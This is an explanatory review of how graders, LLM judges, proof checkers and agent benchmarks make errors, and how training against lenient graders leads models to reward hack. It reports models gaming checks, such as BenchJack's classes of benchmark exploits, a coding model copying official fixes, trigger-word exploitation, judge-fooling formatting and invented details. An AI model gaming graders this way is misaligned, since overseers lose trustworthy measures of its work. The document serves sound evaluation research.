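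Some judges accept replies with no content. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers replaced the answers with single symbols or stock opening phrases. Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. None of these is a current model, but the larger ones were not reliably better at rejecting such replies. Ordinary models rarely submit empty replies, so a false-pass rate measured on ordinary answers would not reveal the problem. It becomes serious when training can reward such replies.

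Judges also score differently depending on whose work they are grading. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven models write projects and grade both their own and each other's. A model scored its own final project about nine percentage points above the other models' average score for it. This gap measures favouritism, not overall leniency, because all seven models could be too generous or too harsh. When the same model graded the same project three times, its scores differed by almost four points on average, so a small difference between two projects' scores may be noise.

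### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. Its core program verifies that each step follows and that the proof establishes the formal statement. It does not check whether that statement expresses the intended problem. Suppose someone translating a problem into Lean writes a theorem about all numbers that are both greater than two and less than one. No such numbers exist, so any conclusion about them is trivially true, and the checker will correctly accept a proof that has nothing to do with the original problem.

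Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that flagged 4,833 items and confirmed 398 of them by mechanical proof. Some were empty statements, which inflate scores, and others were statements that nobody could prove, which lower them. The survey also describes a system that automatically translates answers into formal statements and then proves them. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong. The proofs had passed the checker, so the errors most likely came from the translation. People can compare the formal statement of a single well-known theorem with the original, but that comparison becomes the weak point when there are thousands of machine-translated problems.

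### Agent benchmarks

An agent can run programs, edit files and browse the web, so it may be able to access the grader. Wang and colleagues built a system called BenchJack, in which a coding agent reads a benchmark's code, looks for flaws and tries to exploit them to score highly without doing the tasks. Its exploits may use only the information and actions available to a model in a normal run. The researchers sort the flaws into eight classes.

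| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks where it was a main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the grading | 4 |
| Trust in untrusted reports | The grader relies on results that the agent could have altered | 4 |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the reference solution during the task | 2 |
| Running the agent's material | The grader executes or interprets content that the agent controls | 2 |
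| Weak text matching | The right keywords are enough for a pass | 1 |
| Gaps in scoring logic | The grader checks something easier than the task | 1 |
| Manipulable judge | Text in the output can sway a model acting as judge | 0 |
| Excess permissions | The agent has access that the task does not require | 0 |

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks had two main flaws each. BenchJack reached a near-perfect score on nine of the ten without solving a task. The exception was AgentBench, which combines different kinds of task, so no single exploit covered them all. Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor guide to how exploitable a benchmark is, because one design flaw can inflate a score more than dozens of bugs in individual tasks.

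A near-perfect score from BenchJack is an upper limit on how much a score can be inflated. It doesn't estimate how much published scores have been inflated, since ordinary models usually try to do the task. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which 13 leading models worked on tasks with script-based graders, and the share of exploits ranged from zero to 22.3%. Inflation in practice can still be substantial. Wang and colleagues mention a coding model with a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. In about a quarter of its successes, it had copied the official fix from the project's history.

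### Why the direction differs

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a grader's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, not on whether it is a program or a model. Much of this follows from logic. If a grader checks for a property that all right outputs and some wrong ones have, such as correct behaviour on three inputs, its errors will be false passes. Its errors will be false fails if it checks for a property that some right outputs have but no wrong ones do, such as the exact notation of the answer key.

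A test suite can be both too lenient and too strict. It may try too few inputs and also require a function name that the task never specified. This is how Rajan and OpenAI could find opposite faults in the same benchmark. Rule-based checkers are strict only when they check the answer itself. In a logic benchmark that the survey describes, models had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether they labelled the given examples correctly. After training, one model listed the labels without finding a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

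A check reflects what its author had in mind. Maintainers usually write tests to confirm a fix they have already made and have no reason to consider other fixes, so the tests may depend on the internal details of theirs. A benchmark designer who expects the agent to be honest may leave the grader where the agent can access it.

Tests written by models can wrongly reject correct code. When Rajan used a model to repair weak test suites, 65 of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the project's own correct patch. One test required a function to do the opposite of what its documentation describes. Grading with such tests would replace false passes with false fails.

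### Auditing graders before use

Developers can look for these errors before they train or evaluate a model. Software engineers test programs by feeding them many odd or malformed inputs, a method called fuzzing. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to graders. A program takes tasks with known answers and systematically alters the responses, for example by contradicting the final answer or changing a value. The grader under test and a stricter one both score every response. Responses that only the grader under test accepts show where to look for bugs.

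To test the method, Ray planted realistic bugs in three graders. They accepted 83% of the wrong responses in mathematics, 87% in tool calls (structured requests a model uses to operate other software) and 56% in code. The stricter versions accepted none. These rates are weak evidence about graders in general, because Ray chose both the bugs and the responses. Adding the repairs one at a time was more informative. In mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the number of wrong responses accepted from 100 of 120 to 28. Adding a check for contradictory answers removed none of those, and comparing numbers more strictly then removed them all.

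Ray also ran cases through existing open-source tools. Math-Verify, a widely used answer checker, accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. In all 10, the right number appeared in the text but was not declared as the final answer, and some users might reasonably count those as right. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60. Both tools accepted all 40 right responses, so in this sample the stricter checker did not reject any right response, though Ray presents the choice as a trade-off because that checker accepted fewer responses overall and could read fewer formats. A third tool accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not read any of them.

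A fuzzer that produces only wrong responses will push a grader towards strictness, so an audit needs correct responses too. For each FrontierCode task, the task's author first tries to get a wrong solution past the grader, as a lazy or hostile programmer might, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether it fails. Rajan's simpler safeguard runs every new test on the known correct patch and discards any test the patch fails. Before adding this step, Rajan relied on a model judge, which rated 10 of 11 weak tasks as repaired. After the defective tests were discarded, only 3 tasks were repaired. Letting the model try again raised that to 9, at a total cost of $3.60. A new test could still reject other correct patches, because the safeguard checks only one.

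Repairs also tend to stop the attack that prompted them but not others. When Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the benchmarks, almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack searched for exploits again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the patched benchmarks. After three rounds of attack and repair, that share was below 10% on all four and zero on two of them. Patches did not secure SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The researchers conclude that only a redesign would help benchmarks like these, where the agent can reach the grader or alter the results it relies on.

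## What training against a lenient grader does

No audit finds every error, so developers train models with graders that are sometimes wrong. The harm depends more on whether the model can learn to trigger a grader's errors than on how often the grader makes them. Random errors mostly slow learning, but exploitable errors can stop or reverse it, even if they are rare at the start.

### Random errors

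A grader's errors are random if the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. With the 15% false-pass rate and 5% false-fail rate used earlier, a right answer earns an average reward of 0.95 and a wrong one 0.15. The difference, 0.8, is Youden's index. The 0.15 that right and wrong answers have in common has no effect, because the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward. Gupta and Joshi therefore describe random errors as scaling the learning signal by Youden's index. Training has no signal to use when the index is zero, and it makes wrong answers more likely when the index is negative.

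Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as is usual, changes the scale again. Suppose the model is right 10% of the time and the groups are large. The errors raise the pass rate to 23% and the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.42. The difference in weight between a right and a wrong answer then shrinks to 57% of its error-free size, compared with 80% without the division. False passes weaken the signal more than equally frequent false fails do on hard tasks like this one, and less on easy tasks.

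That may be why studies disagree about which error is worse. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on code with an index of 0.3, in which the model's final score was 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when false fails dominated, and 14.6 when false passes dominated. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites another study, on school mathematics problems, that found false fails more damaging.

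Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their training rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. In another experiment, researchers flipped up to 15% of rewards, a whole group of answers at a time, and the best score stayed within two points of the error-free run.

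Small changes to the set-up can remove this tolerance. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped 30% of rewards, although the index was still 0.4. Flipping the rewards for 10% of individual answers, rather than for whole groups, lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In a third team's experiments, scores fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That team trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, penalized models for moving away from the original, and left out the usual limit on the size of each update. Restoring the limit recovered about six points in a short test. In theory, random errors may only delay learning, but a developer with a fixed budget may never make up the delay.

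### When false passes grow

Errors that the grader repeats can steer a model towards a particular wrong answer, but random errors can't. Moya and colleagues derive the condition under which training increases the share of false passes among a model's passing outputs. As before, the grader never rejects a correct output. C, F and R are the shares of correct, falsely passed and rejected outputs. The measured score is a = C + F, and the share of passes that are false is q = F/a.

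The derivation treats training as a smooth climb, in which the model's parameters always move in the direction that raises the score fastest. This direction is the gradient of a, written ∇a. Each group of outputs also has a direction that raises the logarithm of its own share fastest. Call these u = ∇log C for correct outputs, v = ∇log F for false passes and w = ∇log R for rejected outputs. Then

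∇a = Cu + Fv = a[(1 − q)u + qv].

Because the shares add up to one, the score can rise only if the rejected share falls, so it is also true that ∇a = −(1 − a)w. Multiplying the first expression by 1 − a and the second by a, then adding them, gives

∇a = a(1 − a)[(1 − q)u + qv − w].

The false share q rises exactly when z = log(F/C) rises. The gradient of z is v − u, so during training

dz/dt = (v − u)·∇a = a(1 − a)[(v − u)·(u − w) + q|v − u|²].

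False passes therefore grow as a share of all passes when the expression in square brackets is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the first term in the brackets leakage. It is positive when the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour false passes over correct outputs, and negative when they favour correct outputs over false passes. The second term, which they call hack bias, is never negative. False passes earn reward too, so they influence each update in proportion to their share of passes.

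Suppose patches for the SymPy bug differ only in how far they treat particular numbers as special cases. Correct patches average −1 on this trait, false passes +1 and rejected patches −0.5. The leakage is 2 × (−0.5) = −1, and the bias is 4q, where q is the share of passes that are false. If 30% of passes are false, the sum is −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, so the false share grows. This happens because the average passing patch is at −0.4, slightly above the average rejected patch at −0.5. Training makes the model's patches more like the passing ones and less like the rejected ones, which means more special cases. If fewer than 25% of passes are false, training moves the model the other way. At 10%, for example, the average passing patch is at −0.8, below the average rejected patch.

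The rejected patches matter as much as the passing ones, because the mistakes a grader catches partly determine whether training amplifies the ones it misses. If the rejected patches had averaged +0.5, the leakage would have been −3, and the false share would have shrunk even from a starting value of 30%.

Moya and colleagues ran simulations with these averages, starting with a pass rate of two thirds. The measured score rose in all of them. When 10% of passes were false at the start, the share of correct outputs rose too. When 30% were false at the start, it rose and then fell, and when 50% were, it fell throughout. The condition applies only to a single moment in training, because all three directions change as the model changes. As in the earlier example, a growing share of false passes doesn't always mean fewer correct outputs.

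The researchers then trained a real language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task of replacing each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table. The grader checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint whose last pair was right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint produced a false pass. They first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with 16 answers each. On test prompts, the pass rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the true success rate fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The pass rate rose and true success fell in all five repetitions, but a version that used audits to correct the updates avoided the fall. Because the model had already learned to copy hints, the experiment shows how quickly training can amplify a known false pass, but not how readily a model discovers one.

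### Planted errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied which errors models learn during training. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose correct answers a program can compute, and added different errors to an otherwise perfect grader. They trained two models for 500 steps with each version of the grader, then tested them on 500 new problems.

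| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B, true success rate | OLMo3-7B, true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
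| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two trigger words had such different effects because each came with a different kind of answer. "Certainly" came at the start of ordinary step-by-step working, which was mostly right. Once nearly every output contained it, nearly every output passed and earned the same reward, so the models had nothing to learn from and stopped improving. "Python" came with code and an invented result for that code, so rewarding it trained the models to stop doing the arithmetic.

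To predict which effect a trigger will have, Egashira and colleagues calculate its conditional advantage, which is the average weight that a perfect grader would have given in training to outputs containing the trigger. It is positive if those outputs tend to be better than the others. The researchers then trained OLMo with 51 three-word phrases as triggers.

"Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the original model's outputs and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. Rewarding it left the model with a true success rate of about 2%, because the model repeated its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of outputs. Rewarding it did no harm, and the model reached a true success rate of 89% without using the phrase. "To the result" was common and had a positive conditional advantage, and when it was rewarded the true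 success rate levelled off at 68%. Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage also spread, because the model picked them up along with correct working.

A trigger also has to earn reward reliably. When the grader accepted "python" only half the time, the models did not learn to exploit it, and they learned almost as well as with a perfect grader. When it accepted the word 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen solved only a fifth of the problems at the start, so even at 50% the word would have earned more reward than a real attempt. Real attempts probably became the better option within a few steps, because with less random sampling Qwen solved 53.3% of the problems before any training.

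False-pass rates measured before training would not have predicted these outcomes. One grader accepted near misses both above and below the right answer. In one test, the researchers limited it to one side, which halved the range of wrong answers it accepted. The models still ended up worse, especially OLMo, probably because one-sided rewards pushed their answers steadily too high or too low.

Repeated false fails did much less damage. Even when the grader rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Using the perfect grader at every tenth step turned most of the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step.

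### Degrading a perfect grader

Many graders have to judge something less definite than whether a sum is right, such as the quality of an explanation. Arunkumar and colleagues found a setting in which a program can grade explanations exactly. Their tasks use access rules like those that decide whether an AI agent may use a tool. The rules depend on ten features of a request, which combine in 124,416 ways. A program can check every combination and list the smallest sets of features that settle each decision.

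The model states the decision and cites the features behind it. True quality runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the cited features matter with how completely the model cites one of the smallest sufficient sets. The researchers degraded a perfect grader of true quality in seven ways and trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters against each version for 150 steps, starting from a true quality of 0.731. Where the table gives two figures for one grader, they come from separate runs.

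| Grader | True quality after training |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Used rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Relied on a language model to identify the cited features | 0.865 |
| Could not tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misread 5% of features at random | 0.821 |
| Misread 15% of features at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misread 30% of features at random | 0.641 |
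| Checked only the decision | 0.714 |
| Ignored irrelevant features in the citation | 0.692 |
| Checked only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The model could satisfy the last grader by citing nearly every feature, because doing so always settles the decision. In the two runs with this grader, the model went from citing five or six features to about eight. In the first run, the reported score on new rules reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The grader that ignored irrelevant features had the same weakness, with a reported score of 0.974 when true quality was 0.692. Checking only the decision failed instead because the model's decisions were already right, so all the rewards were equal and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

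The grader with a missing rule gave scores well below true quality, yet the model learned about as much from it as from the perfect grader. Training depends mainly on how a grader ranks outputs, so scores that are wrong by a similar amount for every output do little harm. A developer deciding whether a grader is safe to train on would learn more from how often it ranks the worse of two outputs first than from its score gap.

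A grader that randomly misread each feature 15% of the time did about as much damage here as the most exploitable grader. That is a high level of noise, however, because such a grader misreads at least one of the ten features in about 80% of outputs.

Arunkumar and colleagues also compared graders that tend to score too high with those that tend to score too low. For the same amount of ranking error reaching the model, the lenient graders did 2.3 times as much damage. A second set of runs on different software gave a ratio of 3.2, but with so few graders the ratio could have been anywhere from 1.0 to 10.5. In ten repeat runs of the most exploitable grader with different models and settings, true quality always ended lower than with perfect grading, but by only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. The researchers ruled out several possible explanations for the difference, such as the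 model's numerical precision, but did not find the cause.

### Learned graders

The best-known early measurements of this problem come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. To measure how far a language model had moved from its starting point, they used the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If d is this distance, the true score changed by about

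d(α − βd) when they picked the best of many answers, and
d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning.

The constant α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it erodes, and both differ between the two methods. Each curve rises and then falls, while the smaller reward model's score keeps rising. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the first curve peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers.

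Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep a model near its starting point. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed that this may not help if the grader's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls slowly as its size grows. Suppose the original model has a one in 100 million chance of producing an output that the grader overrates by 10,000 points. Raising that chance to 1% adds 100 points to the average score but only about 0.13 to the KL divergence. The penalty is then small compared with the gain, and the other 99% of outputs need not improve. A pass-or-fail grader can't make errors of this kind because no reward exceeds 1.

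Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of a rise in score reflects real improvement. They trained a small Qwen model and a small Llama model to answer general requests, each against two small reward models, one from each family. The average of two larger reward models served as the measure of true quality. With all scores on a common scale, the unbacked share of the gain is

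1 − (gain in true score) / (gain in measured score).

After 600 steps, this share was 41% and 43% for the Qwen model under the two graders, and 61% and 66% for the Llama model. It grew during training, in one run from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end, so the early gains were mostly real but the later ones mostly were not. True quality levelled off but did not fall, which the researchers attribute to the penalty on KL divergence. These percentages may be too low, because any bias that the larger reward models share with the smaller ones counts as true quality.

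The models' behaviour changed to suit each grader. The Qwen grader gave confident detail higher scores than honest uncertainty. Models trained against it invented details about non-existent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before this training. The Llama grader gave higher scores to displays of diligence, such as lists of resources. After training against that grader, the Qwen model left 67% of factual questions unanswered, up from 10%, and the Llama model left 98% unanswered, up from 21%. The Llama model's rate of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%. The overall measure of quality had levelled off and did not show how much worse the models had become at answering factual questions.

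Failing to penalise a behaviour did not by itself make it more common. Neither grader penalised or rewarded a model for agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, and such agreement did not increase. Training the graders on more data reduced the unbacked share. When Wang and colleagues picked the best of 64 answers without training the model further, that share fell from 42% with graders trained on 5,000 comparisons to 17% with 80,000.

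Chance also affects whether a model learns to exploit a lenient grader. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs, 12 of which used GPT-4o to judge answers to factual questions. In one of the 12, the share of answers judged correct on a separate set of questions jumped from about 5% to about 95% after roughly 400 steps. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the answers, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. The model had learned to write headings, bullet points and sections of supposed context. When Su had the other Qwen3-4B models' answers to the same questions rewritten with similar formatting, their scores rose by 11 to 12 points. The judge's weakness therefore affected other models' answers too, but only one model learned to exploit it. The judge gave the same grade in all five repeat gradings on at least 95%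 of the answers, so its errors were not random.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

A grader can make the same errors throughout training without damaging the model. Zhang used the original tests to reward one group of models and the much larger suite to reward the other. Both groups started from the same coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and trained for 400 steps on the same 250 short Python tasks, with five runs each. Zhang chose the main analyses before collecting the data, which prevented choosing the most striking result afterwards.

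The original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points compared with the larger suite. On 292 other tasks, all scored with larger suites, the two groups of models differed by 0.20 points. The 95% upper limit on any loss from the weaker tests was 0.75 points, half the margin that Zhang had set in advance. However, training improved the models by only about two points on these tasks, so a loss of 0.75 would be roughly a third of the gain. Results for two other small models were also within the margin.

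False passes were common enough that they could have affected training. An audit before training had found that some tasks' tests accepted wrong programs. On these tasks, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every pass was false, so training reinforced only programs that the larger suite rejected.

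A plausible reason for the lack of harm is that the wrong programs shared no trick that a model could carry from one task to another. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. There may have been some harm on the 47 held-out tasks where the original tests accepted some wrong programs. On those tasks, the models trained on such tests finished 1.60 points behind. However, five tasks accounted for 60% of that difference, and it did not clearly appear in the other two models.

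### Which errors a model can reach

Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of these findings by asking whether the model can find and reproduce the grader's error. Random errors, by definition, can't be reproduced. Zhang's false passes were repeatable on each task, but the model seems to have had nothing general to learn from them. Writing "python" was a single habit that worked on every problem, and so was citing every feature. The growth condition fits this explanation, because false passes that never appear among a model's outputs can't influence its training. In Egashira and colleagues' study, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", and the planted error had no effect on it.

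A grading error that a model can't trigger may still do harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that replaced correct entries in an answer key with the model's own wrong answers. The model could not choose which questions had wrong entries, so there was no runaway exploitation of the errors, but accuracy still fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the entries were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

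The grader errors a model can exploit depend on its earlier training. In another experiment from the survey, six models first learned from worked examples, 1.2% of which exploited the grader. Two of them, both Qwen models, then began exploiting it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B hardly exploited the grader.

The effect of a lenient grader also depends on the model's starting ability, so a grader that is safe for a weak model may be unsafe for a stronger one. Arunkumar and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini against the grader that rewards citing nearly everything. When the model started at a true quality of 0.672, it ended 0.017 below the result with perfect grading. When better preparation raised the starting quality to 0.764, the gap grew to 0.087.

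The models in these experiments are small, which seriously limits the evidence. Most have between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters and trained for a few hundred steps. Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 32-billion-parameter model, but leading models are far more capable and may reach errors that none of these could. Zhang makes no claim beyond small models and short training.

The evidence also comes mostly from one model family. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and some Qwen models respond to training in unusual ways. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse when trained with random rewards. One possible reason is that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem,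 it reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

If training only brings out answers a model already knows, the model will seem to tolerate almost any grader. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% with 40% of rewards flipped, but it is a related model tested on the same benchmark, so its score may overstate how much noise training can withstand. This doubt applies less to the results of Egashira and colleagues, who generated new sums for every step and found the same plateaus and collapses in OLMo.

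## Answers that are checked only in part

Even a grader that makes no mistakes will pass wrong work if the errors are in claims, qualities or steps it does not check. Training on its score does not directly correct those errors.

### Dilution

Suppose an answer contains n claims, f of them false, and a fact-checker verifies b claims chosen at random. The checker never misjudges a claim, and the answer passes if all b are true. The chance of missing every false claim is

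C(n − f, b) / C(n, b),

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. With two false claims and five checks, the chance is 22% for an answer of ten claims and 88% for an answer of eighty. This is the false-pass rate for whole answers. It quadruples even though the number of false claims, the number of checks and the checker's accuracy all stay the same.

If a checker verifies b of the n claims in a long answer, chosen at random, the chance of missing all f false claims is about (1 − b/n)ᶠ. For a given number of false claims, this chance depends on the share of claims checked. To catch at least one of two false claims 90% of the time, the checker must verify about 68% of the claims, however long the answer is. If only one claim is false, the checker must verify 90%.

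In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak use the formula to calculate the chance that an answer that passes has no false claims. If half of all answers contain no false claims and half contain two, a ten-claim answer that passes checks on five claims has an 82% chance of having none. For an eighty-claim answer, the chance is 53%, barely above the 50% before the check. Reaching 90% would require checking 7 claims out of 10, or 53 out of 80. Whether a pass justifies using the answer depends on how much harm a bad one does. If the harm is four times the benefit of a good answer, the chance should be at least 80%. Five checks are then enough for an answer with ten claims but not for one with twenty, where the chance is 64%.

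Bańka and Chudziak tested these predictions on FEVEROUS, a dataset whose labels record whether text and tables support each claim. They assembled answers from the claims, half with no false claims and half with two, and ran 20 random audits on each answer. When each audit checked five claims, the share of all answers that passed rose from 61% at ten claims per answer to 94% at eighty. Because only half the answers were free of false claims, the score gap grew from 11 points to 44. A second dataset, FEVER, gave almost the same results. The labels acted as a perfect checker and the sampling was random, as the formula assumes, so the tests confirm the arithmetic but provide little evidence about real fact-checking. Real reviewers may look first at the claims they doubt, and real errors differ in importance.

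Dilution is much weaker when the number of errors grows with the length of the answer. If a fifth of the claims are false at every length, an eighty-claim answer that passes still has a 76% chance of being sound. The problem is worst for long answers that are almost entirely true, which a capable model is likely to write. A model trained on passes could also gain by padding its answers with true but trivial claims, though Bańka and Chudziak did not train a model to test this.

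### Effort and measurement

When a grader checks claims at random, the writer of an answer can't know which ones to get right. But if the grader always checks the same things, the writer can shift effort towards them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem in employment contracts. One of their examples was a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared this would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

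Their simplest result concerns a builder who can put effort into speed or care, when the client can measure only speed. The builder receives a fixed sum plus a bonus for speed, and minds only the total amount of effort, not how it is divided. Without a bonus, the builder is still willing to do a certain amount of work and has no reason to favour either task, so will divide the work as the client asks. With any bonus, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on care and is no harder, so the builder puts no effort into care. If a job done without care is worthless, the best bonus is zero, however well the client can measure speed.

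This extreme result requires the two kinds of effort to be perfect substitutes. In a more general version, when the worker does not mind risk and does some of each task, the best bonus is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much work on one task raises the cost of extra work on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of extra work on the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1, the best bonus is 0.5 when the tasks compete and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5. It rises to 1.5 when work on one task makes the other easier and the ratio is −0.5. This may be a reason to reward scores on a reading test, if children who read better also write better.

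The theory applies only by analogy, because a language model earns no wage and has no private cost of effort. A model learns nothing from equal rewards, as when Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded only decisions that were already right, so the closest equivalent to a fixed wage is leaving the model unchanged. Limits on answer length and training time correspond to limited effort, and some changes to a model's parameters may improve one ability while weakening another. But abilities do not necessarily compete in this way, and training on a measured ability can also improve an unmeasured one.

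Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the theory to AI systems. They assume that quality has N dimensions, of which the evaluator measures only K. Effort is limited, and more effort on a dimension improves it at a diminishing rate. The system behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the dimensions, with these weights:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured dimension
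- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one

Here wᵢ is how much dimension i matters to the designer, rᵢ is the evaluator's reward for it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the system follows the evaluator instead of the designer's aims. Only measured dimensions get the extra λrᵢ, so unmeasured ones receive less effort than the designer would choose.

For example, suppose a designer wants a coding model's patches to be correct and readable and values both equally, but the evaluator measures only correctness. Let λ be 0.5, every w and r be 1, and each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it. The designer would split effort evenly, but the system spends 80% on correctness and 20% on readability. Compared with the even split, correctness is 26% higher, readability is 37% lower, and total quality is only 5% lower. A large shift in effort can therefore do little overall harm, unless the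 neglected quality is essential, as care was for the builder.

The theorem needs the assumption about how the system behaves as well as the axioms, which Wang and Huang present as ones that no alignment researcher should deny. A model partway through training may not divide its effort in the orderly way this assumes. The theorem compares the system with an ideal division of effort, not with the same system before training, so even the unmeasured qualities can improve if training makes a model more capable overall, though by less than they might have. The proof also assumes that effort on one dimension has no effect on another. Wang and Huang argue that links between dimensions would weaken the distortion without removing it.

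Wang and Huang also predict that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because every pair of tools can interact. If each tool and each pair needs its own check, ten tools need 55 checks and twenty need 210. An evaluation team that can build five checks per tool would cover 91% of the checks needed for ten tools and 48% of those needed for twenty. One objection is that a single test of the finished work can cover many interactions at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single score carries only one dimension of information. That reply seems mistaken, because a single score can depend on every dimension. If the score equalled the designer's own total, maximising it would produce no distortion, but such a score is hard to build in practice. The paper contains no experiments, but it proposes giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities that nobody rewards.

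### Rubrics that leave things out

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model trains on rubrics, which are meant to measure many dimensions at once. They used about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. A grader marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share met. The researchers trained their main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, twice in each subject, once against a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once against a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the strict grader and took no part in training.

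Judged by the panel's majority, the weak grader wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of all science criteria on the untrained model's answers, while the strong grader wrongly credited about 5% in each subject. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human experts about as well as the panel's members did, so some of its apparent errors are probably the panel's mistakes.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of the training grader's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. Under the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained against the weak grader in medicine, showed the same rise of about 25 points.

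These percentages include grader inconsistency as well as learned exploitation. A grader that sometimes scores the same answer differently will newly credit some unmet criteria even if the model stays the same, and such errors make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows. The panel's scores are easier to interpret. In the medical run with the weak grader, they rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36 while the training reward kept rising, so by the panel's reading of the rubric, the model was still better than when it started.

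Scores diverged similarly on HealthBench, a separate test of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. By the scores Mahmoud and colleagues list, it lost about a fifth of its gain, although their text says a quarter. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. Chance could account for some of the difference, because there was only one training run for each grader and subject.

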